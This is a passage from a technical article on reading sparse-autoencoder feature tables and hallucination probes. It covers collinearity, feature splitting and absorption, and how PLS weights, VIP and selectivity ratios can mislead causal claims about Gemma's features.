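The mean doesn't rise with length in this way, but it can shrink differences between longer prompts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares pairs of prompts whose activations differ only at the last token. The difference between the two means is therefore the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. The median prompt had 17 to 20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in another, so the same last-token difference was roughly ten times smaller in the second. A probe threshold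 fitted on one dataset will then be wrong for the other.

### Scaling and rare features

PLS maximises covariance with the outcome, and covariance depends on units. It equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so a feature with large activations can get a large weight despite a modest correlation. Researchers can avoid this by standardising each column (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation).

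Standardising can inflate weak activations of rare features. If a feature is active in only one of 1,006 articles, its standardised value there is $\sqrt{1005}$, or about 32 standard deviations, however weak the original activation was. Any two features that are active only in that article also have a correlation of exactly 1. A wide table may contain many such pairs, and the collinearity in each pair comes from a single article.

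A common precaution is to drop features that are active in fewer than a minimum number of articles. The threshold is arbitrary, so it helps to check whether a different one changes the ranking. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful procedure that excludes constant features and repeats the selection and standardisation inside each training fold, so that the held-out examples can't influence either step. Cavus and colleagues instead gave their probe all 348,160 neurons. The Gemma study mentions neither scaling nor filtering, although scikit-learn, a widely used library, standardises columns for PLS by default.

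### How dictionaries produce correlated features

A lot of collinearity remains even after careful pooling and scaling. Much of it comes from the texts, as with the contracts that had both legal words and long sentences, and the autoencoder adds more.

One source of collinearity is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one feature for European cities, while a larger one has separate features for French cities and German cities. These two features are never active on the same token, but an article about European railways will probably mention both countries. Maximum pooling over each article therefore makes their columns in the feature table positively correlated.

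A general feature can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept, which is called absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a feature for cities in the USA that is inactive on "New York" and "Detroit", where features for those cities are active instead. This occurs because training penalises every active feature, and one feature for New York incurs a smaller penalty than one for New York plus one for American cities. The New York feature's direction then includes the general concept. In a feature table, the values in the "cities in the USA" column are too low for articles about New York, and a probe may attribute to the New York feature an effect that belongs to American cities in general.

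Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider. Chanin and colleagues found that narrow dictionaries have a different problem, which they call hedging. An autoencoder with too few features to represent two correlated quantities separately mixes part of one into the feature for the other.

Their smallest example has two true features with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an autoencoder with only one feature to learn. In one experiment, $f_1$ appears alone in 20 per cent of inputs, both appear in 5 per cent, and $f_2$ never appears alone. Suppose the learned direction is $f_1\cos\theta + f_2\sin\theta$. Leaving aside the bias term, the reconstruction error is smallest when the average squared projection of the inputs onto this direction is largest. That average is

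$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 .$$

At $\theta = 0$ the autoencoder would represent $f_1$ cleanly, but the maximum is at $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$. When Chanin and his co-authors trained an autoencoder on such data, it did learn a direction with about a quarter as much $f_2$ as $f_1$. When the two features were negatively correlated, the autoencoder mixed in a negative amount of $f_2$. When they were independent, it learned $f_1$ correctly. It also learned both features correctly when they were merely correlated and it had enough capacity to represent both.

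The researchers tested real autoencoders for hedging by adding 64 new features to each one, continuing training, and measuring how far the old directions moved along the new ones compared with random directions. On Gemma-2-2b, they tried widths from 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging fell sharply as width increased, but every autoencoder still showed some. Absorption becomes more severe in wider dictionaries, so changing the width reduces one distortion but worsens the other.

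An autoencoder with enough features can still learn the wrong ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) varied L0, the average number of features active at once, using a toy dataset with 50 correlated true features, 11 of them active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At 18 it still learned many of them correctly, but at 5 every learned feature was a mixture of true features. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant keeping the wrong one.

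In a smaller toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder at the correct solution and set L0 slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from that solution. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, probes worked best at an L0 of about 200, but many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. They conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse. The evidence from the two language models is indirect, because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

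If two learned features each contain some of the same true feature, both may activate whenever it is present. A high correlation in the feature table can therefore come from the texts, the language model or the autoencoder, and the table alone doesn't show which.

### Correlated activations and overlapping directions

Two features are correlated when their activations rise and fall together over examples. Their directions overlap when the decoder adds similar vectors for them. Researchers measure this overlap with the cosine, which is $\cos(d_i, d_j) = d_i \cdot d_j$ for directions of length one. Interpretability researchers often use the cosine because they can calculate it from the autoencoder's weights without running the model on any text. But as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out, the cosine doesn't measure whether two features are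 active on the same tokens.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can match completely in direction but not at all in when they are active, or the reverse, even in an autoencoder with perfect reconstruction. In their idealised model of splitting, the specific features share one direction, so their cosine is 1, but are never active on the same input. Conversely, a feature for legal words and one for long sentences could be active in exactly the same contracts but have perpendicular directions.

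The two measures sometimes agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares a GPT-2 autoencoder of 768 features with one of 1,536. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in activation similarity. But each pair had one feature from each autoencoder, so a high cosine often meant that both had learned the same feature. The result therefore doesn't justify using the cosine to find correlated features within one autoencoder. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures cosine and activation similarity separately for every feature, which is safer.

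A probe uses only the features' activations, so its coefficients become unstable when those activations are correlated, whether or not the features' directions overlap. Overlapping directions matter more for interventions, because editing one feature also moves the model's hidden state along the other's direction.

The distinction is important for interpreting a 2026 study of coherent dictionaries, meaning dictionaries in which many directions overlap. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured overlap among the active features with a condition number,

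$$\kappa(G) = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(G)}{\lambda_{\min}(G)}, \qquad G = D_A^\top D_A ,$$

where the columns of $D_A$ are the directions of the active features and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $G$. Perpendicular directions give 1, and the number grows without limit as some direction becomes a combination of the others. On synthetic data with strongly overlapping directions, an autoencoder with an elastic net penalty (a mixture of absolute and squared penalties) had a condition number of 769. Their own version, which adapts the penalty to each feature, reduced it to about 21.

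On the small language model Pythia 70M, the median for the elastic net was above $10^{13}$. Part of that may only reflect the number of active features, because Pythia's activation vectors have 512 coordinates and any set of more than 512 directions must contain some that are combinations of the others. Chaudhry and colleagues also found nearly identical directions in autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest activations, with a highest cosine of 0.99 on Pythia and 1.00 on Llama 3.1 8B. Their adaptive version had less extreme overlap but reconstructed the activations less accurately. All these figures describe decoder directions. Even with a well-conditioned decoder, the feature table can be badly collinear if the same concepts always appear together in the texts.

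### Measuring collinearity in the table

The first thing to calculate is the correlation between each pair of columns,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_a (x_{ai}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{aj}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_a (x_{ai}-\bar{x}_i)^2 \,\sum_a (x_{aj}-\bar{x}_j)^2}} .$$

Subtracting the means matters because, without this step, any two features that are always active at a roughly steady level get a value near 1, even if their small variations are unrelated. Suvorikova and colleagues use a version without it, which suits their purpose. After subtracting the means, researchers can cluster features with a correlation above, say, 0.7 in absolute value, and report which cluster predicts hallucination instead of naming one of its members.

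Cavus and colleagues applied this threshold to the "hallucination neurons" their probe had selected. Of 22 selections across three question-answering datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out. The probe used an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one member of a correlated group and set the others' coefficients to zero. When the researchers refitted it with an L2 penalty, which spreads the coefficients over the group, at most a quarter of the original selections on any dataset were still among the top neurons, and on one dataset none were. The study examined neurons rather than autoencoder features, but the same thing can happen in any table with correlated columns.

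Pairwise correlations can miss a dependence that involves several columns. In the small network described earlier, $u_2 = u_1 + u_3$ in every row, but the three correlations are only 0.82, 0.58 and 0. The variance inflation factor (VIF) catches such cases. For feature $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the column's variance that a linear regression on all the other columns explains. In ordinary regression, the variance of a feature's estimated coefficient is this many times what it would be if the column were uncorrelated with the rest. A common rule of thumb treats values above 5 or 10 as a problem. In the small network all three values are infinite.

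The condition number describes the whole table at once. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the standardised table $X$, which is the square root of the ratio of eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. (Chaudhry and colleagues don't take the square root, so their 769 corresponds to about 28 on this scale.) Values above about 30 usually count as serious. For a table with only two columns, the measures are related as follows:

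| Correlation | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 | 14 |

So a correlation of 0.7 with a single other feature makes a coefficient only moderately less certain. The danger comes from stronger correlations, such as the maximum of 0.97 that Cavus and colleagues found, or from many moderately correlated features that together reproduce a column.

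### More features than examples

The VIF and the condition number are of no use for the full Gemma table, because both are infinite whatever the data. Centring makes each column's 1,006 entries sum to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the other 1,005, and at most 1,005 rows are independent. A matrix has as many independent columns as independent rows, so at most 1,005 of the 16,384 columns can be independent. In each round of ten-fold cross-validation, with about 905 training articles, the limit is about 904.

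It follows that there are many ways to change the coefficients without changing any prediction for these articles. If $X$ is the centred table, the vectors $v$ with $Xv = 0$ form a space of at least $16{,}384 - 1{,}005 = 15{,}379$ dimensions. For any coefficient vector $\beta$ and any number $c$,

$$X(\beta + c\,v) = X\beta .$$

A probe's coefficients can therefore move any distance along any of these directions without changing the fit. The data determine an individual coefficient only if its column is not a combination of the others, which will rarely be true with this many columns, even if the features are unrelated. More articles would help with that part of the problem, although a unique least-squares solution would need at least 16,385 articles in total. They would help much less with features that occur together in every article of the same kind.

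Using only the ten top features in the calculation gives finite values, but these measure only how well the ten can be distinguished from one another. Supporting the driver claim also requires distinguishing them from the other 16,374 features.

The fitting method determines which of the equally good coefficient vectors a probe ends up with. An L1 penalty tends to produce a few large coefficients and an L2 penalty many small ones, while PLS builds its coefficients from a few components.

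## Fitting partial least squares and reading its outputs

A fitted partial least squares (PLS) model gives each feature several numbers, including weights, loadings and a regression coefficient, and these can rank the features differently. Chemists have disagreed for decades about which ones to read.

### From econometrics to spectra

Herman Wold developed the precursors of PLS for economic models at Uppsala University in Sweden in the mid-1960s, according to Saga of PLS's *Commented Timeline*. His procedures built weighted sums of variables through repeated least-squares regressions. In the early 1980s his son Svante Wold and Harald Martens adapted them to chemical data. All three published the result in *The multivariate calibration problem in chemistry solved by the PLS method* (Wold, Martens and Wold, 1983).

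The method suited near-infrared spectroscopy, where an instrument records how much light a sample absorbs at many wavelengths and a formula converts the readings into a quantity such as sugar content. Substances absorb near-infrared light in broad, overlapping bands, so neighbouring wavelengths give almost the same reading. Davies, in *The last furlong (4). Multi-variable regression*, recalls trying in 1980 to use ordinary regression on readings from an instrument with 19 filters. It was easy to get a formula that looked useful but very difficult to get a stable one. Two years later the laboratory bought an instrument that measured 700 wavelengths. Finding the best pair of wavelengths then meant choosing among 244,650 pairs, and even a shortcut took about 20 hours of computing.

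Spectroscopists also tend to have more wavelengths than samples. *Introduction to the pls Package* (Mevik and Wehrens, 2024) uses a dataset of 60 gasolines measured at 401 wavelengths, which has the same problem as the Gemma table. Mevik and Wehrens believe the field of near-infrared spectroscopy would not exist without a method for such data.

Davies reports in *Uncertainty testing in PLS regression* that statisticians' reluctance to accept PLS irritated Martens for many years. Chemists were divided too. According to *Introduction to multivariate calibration in analytical chemistry*, many Scandinavian chemists used PLS for almost every regression problem, while a classic textbook in the field did not mention it.

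### The algorithm for one outcome

Ergon (2009), in *Re-interpretation of NIPALS results solves PLSR inconsistency problem*, gives a compact version of the algorithm. It starts with the centred feature table, $X_0 = X$, and the centred hallucination scores, $y$. For each component $k = 1, \dots, K$, the steps are:

1. **Weights.** Calculate each column's covariance with the scores, and scale the resulting vector to length one: $w_k = X_{k-1}^\top y \,/\, \lVert X_{k-1}^\top y \rVert$.
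2. **Component values.** Give each article a single number, the weighted sum of its features: $t_k = X_{k-1} w_k$.
3. **Outcome loading.** Regress the hallucination scores on the component values: $q_k = y^\top t_k \,/\, t_k^\top t_k$.
4. **Loadings.** Regress every column of the table on the component values: $p_k = X_{k-1}^\top t_k \,/\, t_k^\top t_k$.
5. **Deflation.** Subtract from the table everything that the component accounts for: $X_k = X_{k-1} - t_k p_k^\top$.

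After deflation, no remaining column has any correlation with $t_k$, so the next component has to use different information. The prediction is the sum of the component values, each multiplied by its outcome loading. To write it as a formula on the original features, put the weight vectors side by side in a matrix $W$, the loadings in $P$ and the outcome loadings in a vector $q$. The regression coefficients are then

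$$\hat\beta = W (P^\top W)^{-1} q .$$

With several outcomes, a matrix $Q^\top$ replaces $q$. Every weight vector after the first applies to a deflated table, and the middle factor, $(P^\top W)^{-1}$, corrects for this. The product $R = W(P^\top W)^{-1}$ contains the equivalent weights for the original table.

The first step makes the covariance between $t_k$ and $y$ as large as possible for weights of length one. The squared covariance can be written as

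$$\mathrm{Cov}(t,y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(t)\,\mathrm{Corr}(t,y)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

so a component can come first because it varies a great deal, even if it predicts the outcome only moderately well. This happened with the gasolines. In a model of octane number that Mevik and Wehrens fitted to 50 of them, the first component accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the spectra but only 29 per cent of the variation in octane. The second covered another 7 per cent of the spectra and raised the share of octane explained to 97 per cent. Anyone who read only the first component's weights would have learned mostly how gasolines differ in general.

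PLS sets to zero any part of the coefficients that the data leave undetermined. Each weight vector is a weighted sum of the table's rows, as are the final coefficients. The coefficients therefore have no component along any direction $v$ with $Xv = 0$. This is a reasonable convention, but it comes from the algorithm and not from the articles.

### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose the legal-vocabulary and long-sentence features are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9, instead of nearly 1 as before. In suitable units, the hallucination score has a covariance of 1 with the legal feature and 0.9 with the sentence feature. The score would have these covariances if it were the legal feature plus noise unrelated to either feature.

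The vector of covariances, $(1,\ 0.9)$, has length $\sqrt{1.81} = 1.345$, so the first weights are

$$w_1 = (0.743,\ 0.669).$$

The component values have variance $1 + 2(0.9)(0.743)(0.669) = 1.895$. The legal feature's covariance with the component is $0.743 + 0.9 \times 0.669 = 1.345$, and the sentence feature's is $0.9 \times 0.743 + 0.669 = 1.338$. Dividing both by 1.895 gives the loadings,

$$p_1 = (0.710,\ 0.706).$$

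The loadings are almost equal because each feature rises and falls with a component made from both features. The outcome loading is $1.345/1.895 = 0.710$, and multiplying the weights by it gives coefficients of 0.528 and 0.475 for a one-component probe.

This probe splits the credit almost evenly between the two features, although the legal feature alone would predict the score as well as any linear formula using both. The probe still captures $1.81/1.895$, or 95.5 per cent, of the variance that the two features can predict.

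With one component, each coefficient is the feature's covariance with the outcome divided by a constant shared by all features, here 1.895. The ranking of coefficients is therefore the same as it would be if each feature were examined separately, ignoring the correlations between them.

The second component recovers the missing 4.5 per cent. After deflation, the remaining covariances with the score are 0.045 for the legal feature and −0.050 for the sentence feature, which gives weights of 0.669 and −0.743. This component measures a contrast, roughly how far an article's legal vocabulary exceeds the amount expected from its sentences. Its outcome loading is 0.669. Combining the two weight vectors gives final coefficients of exactly 1 and 0.

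Ordinary least squares gives the same answer. Ergon shows that the two methods always agree when PLS uses as many components as there are features and the table has more rows than columns. So the sentence feature's coefficient can be 0.475 or 0, depending on the number of components, which researchers usually choose by cross-validation.

### Ridge and lasso on the same pair

Ordinary regression is fragile here because it magnifies small differences. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two covariances with the outcome and $\rho$ is the correlation between the features, then

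$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{1+\rho}, \qquad \beta_1 - \beta_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{1-\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, the difference between the coefficients is ten times the difference between the covariances. Ridge regression adds its L2 penalty strength, $\lambda$, to the denominators of both the sum and the difference of the coefficients. For $\lambda = 0.1$, this hardly changes the sum but halves the difference. The lasso, with its L1 penalty, gives a nonzero coefficient only to the feature with the slightly larger covariance.

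The table gives both coefficients, with the legal feature's first. The last column gives them after the covariances change by 0.02, as they easily might in another sample of articles.

| Method | Covariances 1 and 0.9 | Covariances 1.02 and 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.20 and −0.20 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.73 and 0.23 | 0.83 and 0.13 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.95 and 0 | 0.97 and 0 |
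| PLS, one component | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.54 and 0.47 |

In the last column, ordinary regression gives the sentence feature a negative coefficient even though longer sentences go with more hallucination. If the two covariances were swapped, the lasso's whole coefficient would move to the sentence feature, so the lasso is less stable than it looks. The coefficients in the middle column differ widely between methods, yet every method keeps more than 95 per cent of the predictable variance.

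University College Dublin's *PLS Tutorial* (2013) lists two datasets, each with six samples and two nearly identical predictors. They differ in one entry, which is 0.23 in the first and 0.21 in the second. Ordinary regression gives coefficients of 2.96 and 0.28 for the first dataset but 10.3 and −6.92 for the second. PLS gives 1.60 and 1.62 for both datasets.

Stable coefficients are good for prediction, but here they are stable because PLS splits the credit almost evenly between the columns, even when they differ slightly. Mevik and Wehrens note that PLS usually predicts about as well as ridge regression and behaves much like it. Similar rankings from the two methods are therefore weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be.

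Methods that keep only a few features give a result that looks cleaner than a ridge or PLS ranking, but they can drop the cause. Westad and Marini, in *Variable Selection and Redundancy in Multivariate Regression Models* (2022), imagine a model of cirrhosis that can use age, sex and alcohol consumption. A stepwise procedure might keep sex and drop alcohol, the actual cause, because men on average drink more than women.

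### VIP and the rule of one

A PLS model with several components has several weights for each feature. VIP, which Suresh and colleagues used to choose their ten features, combines them into one number. For a table with $m$ features,

$$\mathrm{VIP}_j = \sqrt{\,m\,\frac{\sum_k s_k\, w_{jk}^2}{\sum_k s_k}}, \qquad s_k = q_k^2\, t_k^\top t_k ,$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in component $k$, and $s_k$ is the amount of variation in the outcome that the component explains. In the gasoline model with two components, for example, the second component would count for about 70 per cent of every wavelength's squared VIP.

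For the pair of text features, one component gives $\sqrt{2} \times 0.743 = 1.05$ for legal vocabulary and 0.95 for long sentences. Adding the second component leaves both values unchanged to two decimals, because it explains only 4.5 per cent of the predictable variance, but it moves the coefficients from a nearly even split to 1 and 0.

A common rule counts a feature as important if its VIP is above 1. The number comes from the formula and not from any evidence about importance. Each weight vector has length one, so its squared entries add up to one, and therefore

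$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \mathrm{VIP}_j^2 = \frac{\sum_k s_k \sum_j w_{jk}^2}{\sum_k s_k} = 1 .$$

The mean squared VIP is 1 in every PLS model, so unless all features have the same VIP, some must be above 1, even if the outcome is random.

Suppose 16,384 standardised features are unrelated to one another and to the hallucination score. Their sample covariances with the score are then approximately normally distributed around zero, and in a one-component probe each VIP is about the absolute value of a standard normal draw. About 32 per cent of the features, or some 5,200, would pass the rule by chance, and the top ten would have VIPs of roughly 3.4 or more. The Gemma probe predicted held-out articles, so its features can't all be noise, but we can't tell from a high VIP which ones are noise.

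The rule also depends on how many features are in the table. If we add 98 features that have no covariance with the score, the weights of the legal and sentence features stay the same, but their one-component VIPs rise from 1.05 and 0.95 to 7.4 and 6.7, because $m$ has gone from 2 to 100. Dropping rare features has the opposite effect, so VIPs aren't comparable between tables with different numbers of features.

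Feature splitting affects the ranking. If a rare concept has one feature, that feature's standardised column might have a covariance of 0.2 with the score. If the autoencoder instead divides the concept evenly among four features that are never active in the same article, each has a covariance of about 0.1. All four could then rank below the single feature of a less predictive concept.

Some analysts use a lower threshold. JMP's *Variable Importance Plot*, part of the guide to a statistics program, uses 0.8 and suggests removing a variable only if both its VIP and its coefficient are small. With two components, the sentence feature would fail the rule of one but pass at 0.8, although its coefficient is zero. In the noise example, a threshold of 0.8 would keep about 42 per cent of the features instead of 32. Uninformative variable elimination, a method Westad and Marini describe, provides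 a better reference point. It adds columns of random numbers to the table and removes any real variable that behaves no differently from them.

### The selectivity ratio

Rajalahti, Arneberg and colleagues (2009), in *Biomarker discovery in mass spectral profiles by means of selectivity ratio plot*, proposed a measure that compares each feature with the finished prediction. They first turn the whole model into a single component by projecting the table onto the regression coefficients:

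$$t_{\mathrm{TP}} = \frac{X\hat\beta}{\lVert \hat\beta \rVert} .$$

These values are proportional to the predictions. For each feature, the selectivity ratio is the variance that this component explains divided by the variance that it leaves unexplained. If $r_j$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and the prediction, this comes to

$$\mathrm{SR}_j = \frac{r_j^2}{1 - r_j^2}.$$

The ratio is very high for a feature that always moves with the prediction and low for one that also responds to many things unrelated to the prediction, even if that feature contributes to the formula. With one component, the ratios are 21.3 for the legal feature and 17.1 for the sentence feature. With two components, the prediction equals the legal feature, so that feature's ratio is infinite. The sentence feature still has a ratio of 4.3, even though its coefficient is zero.

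The selectivity ratio compares features with the prediction, not with the true hallucination score. At an $R^2$ of 0.271, the Gemma probe's predictions would have a correlation of about 0.52 with the true scores. A feature that matched those predictions perfectly would have an infinite selectivity ratio but account for only 27 per cent of the variation in the hallucination scores.

Rajalahti and colleagues tested the selectivity ratio by adding known peptides and proteins to some portions of cerebrospinal fluid, then fitting PLS models to tell the spiked samples from the originals. The ratio found added peptides at concentrations down to at least 400 picomolar with few false candidates, and it did better than several common alternatives. This is good evidence that the ratio can find variables that differ between two groups. It is less reassuring for a feature table, because the researchers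 knew what they had added, whereas nobody knows the correct list of features for Gemma's hallucinations.

Kvalheim (2020), in *Variable importance*, compared the selectivity ratio with significance multivariate correlation (sMC) on data from chromatography, infrared spectroscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance. sMC uses the regression coefficients in place of each feature's covariance with the prediction. In the two-component example, it would give the sentence feature exactly zero instead of 4.3. Kvalheim found the selectivity ratio better for interpretation and for finding biomarkers, and argued that sMC does worse because it mixes variation that predicts the outcome with variation that doesn't. Kvalheim co-invented the selectivity ratio, so a comparison by someone else would be more persuasive.

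Choosing variables purely to improve prediction is no substitute for such measures. *Variable importance in latent variable regression models* (2014) gives an example in which doing so discarded the most selective variables. This makes sense when several variables carry the same information, since removing one of them barely worsens the predictions.

Chemists now often use VIP and the selectivity ratio together to decide what to test. In *Bioactive compound identification without fractionation*, Abraham, Custer and colleagues (2025) looked for the compounds that make some basil extracts toxic to a line of human colorectal cancer cells. Their data covered 40 extracts and about 1,600 chemical signals. After removing unreliable signals, they shortened the list with the lasso, fitted PLS to the remaining signals, and used both measures to help pick out four. They could identify only one of the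 four, tentatively, as gallic acid. They then confirmed that purified gallic acid was toxic to the cells.

The last step supports the claim about gallic acid in a way that no ranking could. But it doesn't show how much of the difference between extracts gallic acid explains, and the lasso could have removed other toxic compounds that occur alongside gallic acid.

### Which output to read

The outputs conflict on the two text features because they measure different things. In each pair below, the legal feature comes first. The last column shows the second component alone for weights and loadings, and the whole two-component model for the other outputs.

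| Output | What it measures | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Covariance with the outcome, after removing earlier components | 0.743, 0.669 | 0.669, −0.743 |
| Loading | How strongly the feature varies along with the component | 0.710, 0.706 | 0.669, −0.743 |
| Regression coefficient | Change in the prediction if this feature rises by one unit and the other stays put | 0.528, 0.475 | 1, 0 |
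| VIP | Squared weights, averaged according to how much of the outcome each component explains | 1.05, 0.95 | 1.05, 0.95 |
| Selectivity ratio | How closely the feature follows the prediction | 21.3, 17.1 | infinite, 4.3 |

Much of the chemists' disagreement is about what a PLS model represents. *Different kinds of PLS weights, loadings, and what to look at?* (2009), a post by the chemometrics software company Eigenvector, describes two views. On the latent-variable view, a few underlying phenomena, such as the concentrations of a few substances, produce both the spectrum and the outcome. The components stand for those phenomena, and the loadings are the numbers to read because they show how each phenomenon appears in the spectrum. The post's author and Svante Wold, who wrote a paper together on the subject, both favour this view.

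On the other view, PLS is a way to stabilise an ordinary regression. The components then serve only to restrict the coefficients, and the numbers to read are the weights that make up those coefficients. The post describes loadings as "really a red herring" from this perspective.

In *Interpretation of regression coefficients under a latent variable regression model*, Burnham, MacGregor and Viveros (2001) discuss a latent-variable model, in which the features don't act on the outcome because both depend on the underlying phenomena. The model therefore contains no regression coefficients, and analysts who calculate confidence intervals for them have to define the quantity they are estimating. They offer two definitions that fit the model, and argue that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to predict, screen variables or interpret the system.

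They also show, for a simple case, that the relative sizes of PLS coefficients tend to reflect the loadings, while ordinary regression coefficients also depend on the noise in each predictor. For example, suppose two features each equal the same underlying quantity plus independent noise, with a noise variance of 0.1 in one and 0.4 in the other. Ordinary regression gives the cleaner feature four times the coefficient of the noisier one, while one-component PLS on the unstandardised columns gives them equal coefficients. Giving the cleaner feature more weight improves prediction, but the underlying quantity contributes equally to both features.

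The latent-variable view is plausible for a feature table. A component might represent a type of document, such as contracts, that makes many features more active and also makes summarising harder. But a researcher who accepts this view should interpret and label the component, and has little reason to publish a list of ten individual features.

Even then, the loadings depend on the algorithm. As Ergon explains, Wold's version of PLS produces uncorrelated component values, while Martens's original version produces perpendicular loadings. The two give identical predictions, but in Martens's version the loadings are the same as the weights. The first component's loadings for the text features would therefore be 0.743 and 0.669, which clearly ranks the features, instead of 0.710 and 0.706, which makes them look interchangeable.

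Software can hide such choices. Minitab is another statistics program, and its guide *X- and y-statistics for Partial Least Squares Regression* states that loadings indicate a term's importance to a component but does not mention the other view. Programs also differ in whether "weights" means $W$ or $R$. The second component's weights are 0.669 and −0.743 in $W$ but 0.706 and −0.710 in $R$. *Some common misunderstandings in chemometrics* (Kjeldahl and Bro, 2010) lists uncritical use of software among the causes of mistakes in the field, and holds the analyst responsible for choosing what suits the purpose.

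Seasholtz and Kowalski in 1990, and Brown and Green in 2009, cautioned chemists against reading a plot of regression coefficients as if it were the spectrum of the substance they wanted to measure. The habit persists in Eigenvector's *Regression vector ChatGPT report* (2025), where ChatGPT interprets the coefficients of a PLS model that predicts real extract, a measure of dissolved solids such as sugars. It attributes large coefficients at about 1,200 to 1,400 nanometres to sugar. It also warns that the coefficients between 1,400 and 2,200 nanometres are noisy and may be spurious, but then treats strong coefficients near 1,450 and 1,900 as chemically meaningful. There was a plausible explanation for each peak, whether or not the peak was reliable. It is easy to make the same mistake with labelled features, since somebody can usually explain why "legal terms" or "expressions of doubt" would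 matter to hallucination.

Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, observes that most regression models aren't specifically suited to questions about importance, so it helps to state the question before choosing an output. Suresh and colleagues say that their ten features influence predicted scores. The natural measure of that influence is the regression coefficient multiplied by the feature's standard deviation, which gives the change in the prediction for a typical change in the feature. VIP can't replace this measure. In the two-component example, the sentence feature has a VIP of 0.95, yet replacing its whole column with random numbers wouldn't change the fitted formula's predictions at all. The two measures may rank the Gemma probe's features in largely the same order, and printing the coefficients next to the VIPs would show whether they do.

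## Why a large weight or loading need not mark a cause

Printing the coefficients next to the VIPs would show what the Gemma probe relies on, but not what Gemma itself relies on. A better probe would not settle that either, because even with unlimited articles, a probe can give a large coefficient or VIP to a feature that has no effect on the model's output, and a small one to a feature that has a considerable effect.

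### Three causal arrangements behind one table

The legal-vocabulary feature $x_1$ and the long-sentence feature $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and their covariances with the hallucination score $y$ are 1 and 0.9. At least three mechanisms would produce these numbers. In the formulas below, every $e$ is independent random noise. The variance of $e_1$ and $e_2$ is 0.19, which keeps both features standardised.

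In the first arrangement, only the legal feature affects the score, so $y = x_1 + e$. The sentence feature still correlates with the score because contracts have both legal words and long sentences.

In the second, an earlier layer computes some quantity $u$, such as how much the document resembles a contract, and both features merely read it out:

$$x_1 = u, \qquad x_2 = 0.9\,u + e_2, \qquad y = u + e .$$

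The later layers get $u$ by another route, perhaps from a different token position, so neither feature affects the score.

In the third, the sentence feature belongs to an earlier layer than the legal feature and acts through it:

$$x_1 = 0.9\,x_2 + e_1, \qquad y = x_1 + e .$$

Now suppose that somebody raises one feature by one unit while the model runs. The score changes by these amounts:

| Arrangement | Raising the legal feature | Raising the sentence feature |
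|---|---|---|
| Only the legal feature acts | 1 | 0 |
| Both features read out an upstream quantity | 0 | 0 |
| The sentence feature acts through the legal feature | 1 | 0.9 |

PLS gives the same output in all three cases. The coefficients for the legal and sentence features are 0.528 and 0.475 with one component, and 1 and 0 with two. The one-component coefficients don't match the effects in any of the cases. The two-component coefficients match them in the first case. In the second, the legal feature has a coefficient of 1 but no effect. In the third, the sentence feature's coefficient of 0 is correct only in the sense that the feature has no effect when the legal feature is held fixed. But when a feature is switched off, the later layers are normally allowed to respond, and the sentence feature's effect is then 0.9.

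If all the variables are normally distributed, the three arrangements produce the same joint distribution, so fitting ridge regression, the lasso or a neural network to this table would not show which arrangement produced it.

Knowledge from outside the table can narrow the choice. All the features in the Gemma probe come from layer 11, and features at the same layer can't act through one another during a run, which rules out the third arrangement. Telling the first two apart requires an intervention.

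### Features that cancel noise

In the three arrangements, both features are at least correlated with the score. A probe can also give a large coefficient to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains how this happens with brain recordings. Many neuroscientists took a large weight on an electrode as a sign that the activity they were studying appeared there. In the paper's example, a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

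Their smallest example has two measurement channels,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d ,$$

where $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ is an unrelated distractor, such as the heartbeat. The best linear predictor of $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers it exactly. The weights are 1 and −1, equally large, although the second channel contains no signal. A variable like $x_2$ is called a suppressor, because the predictor uses it to suppress noise in another variable.

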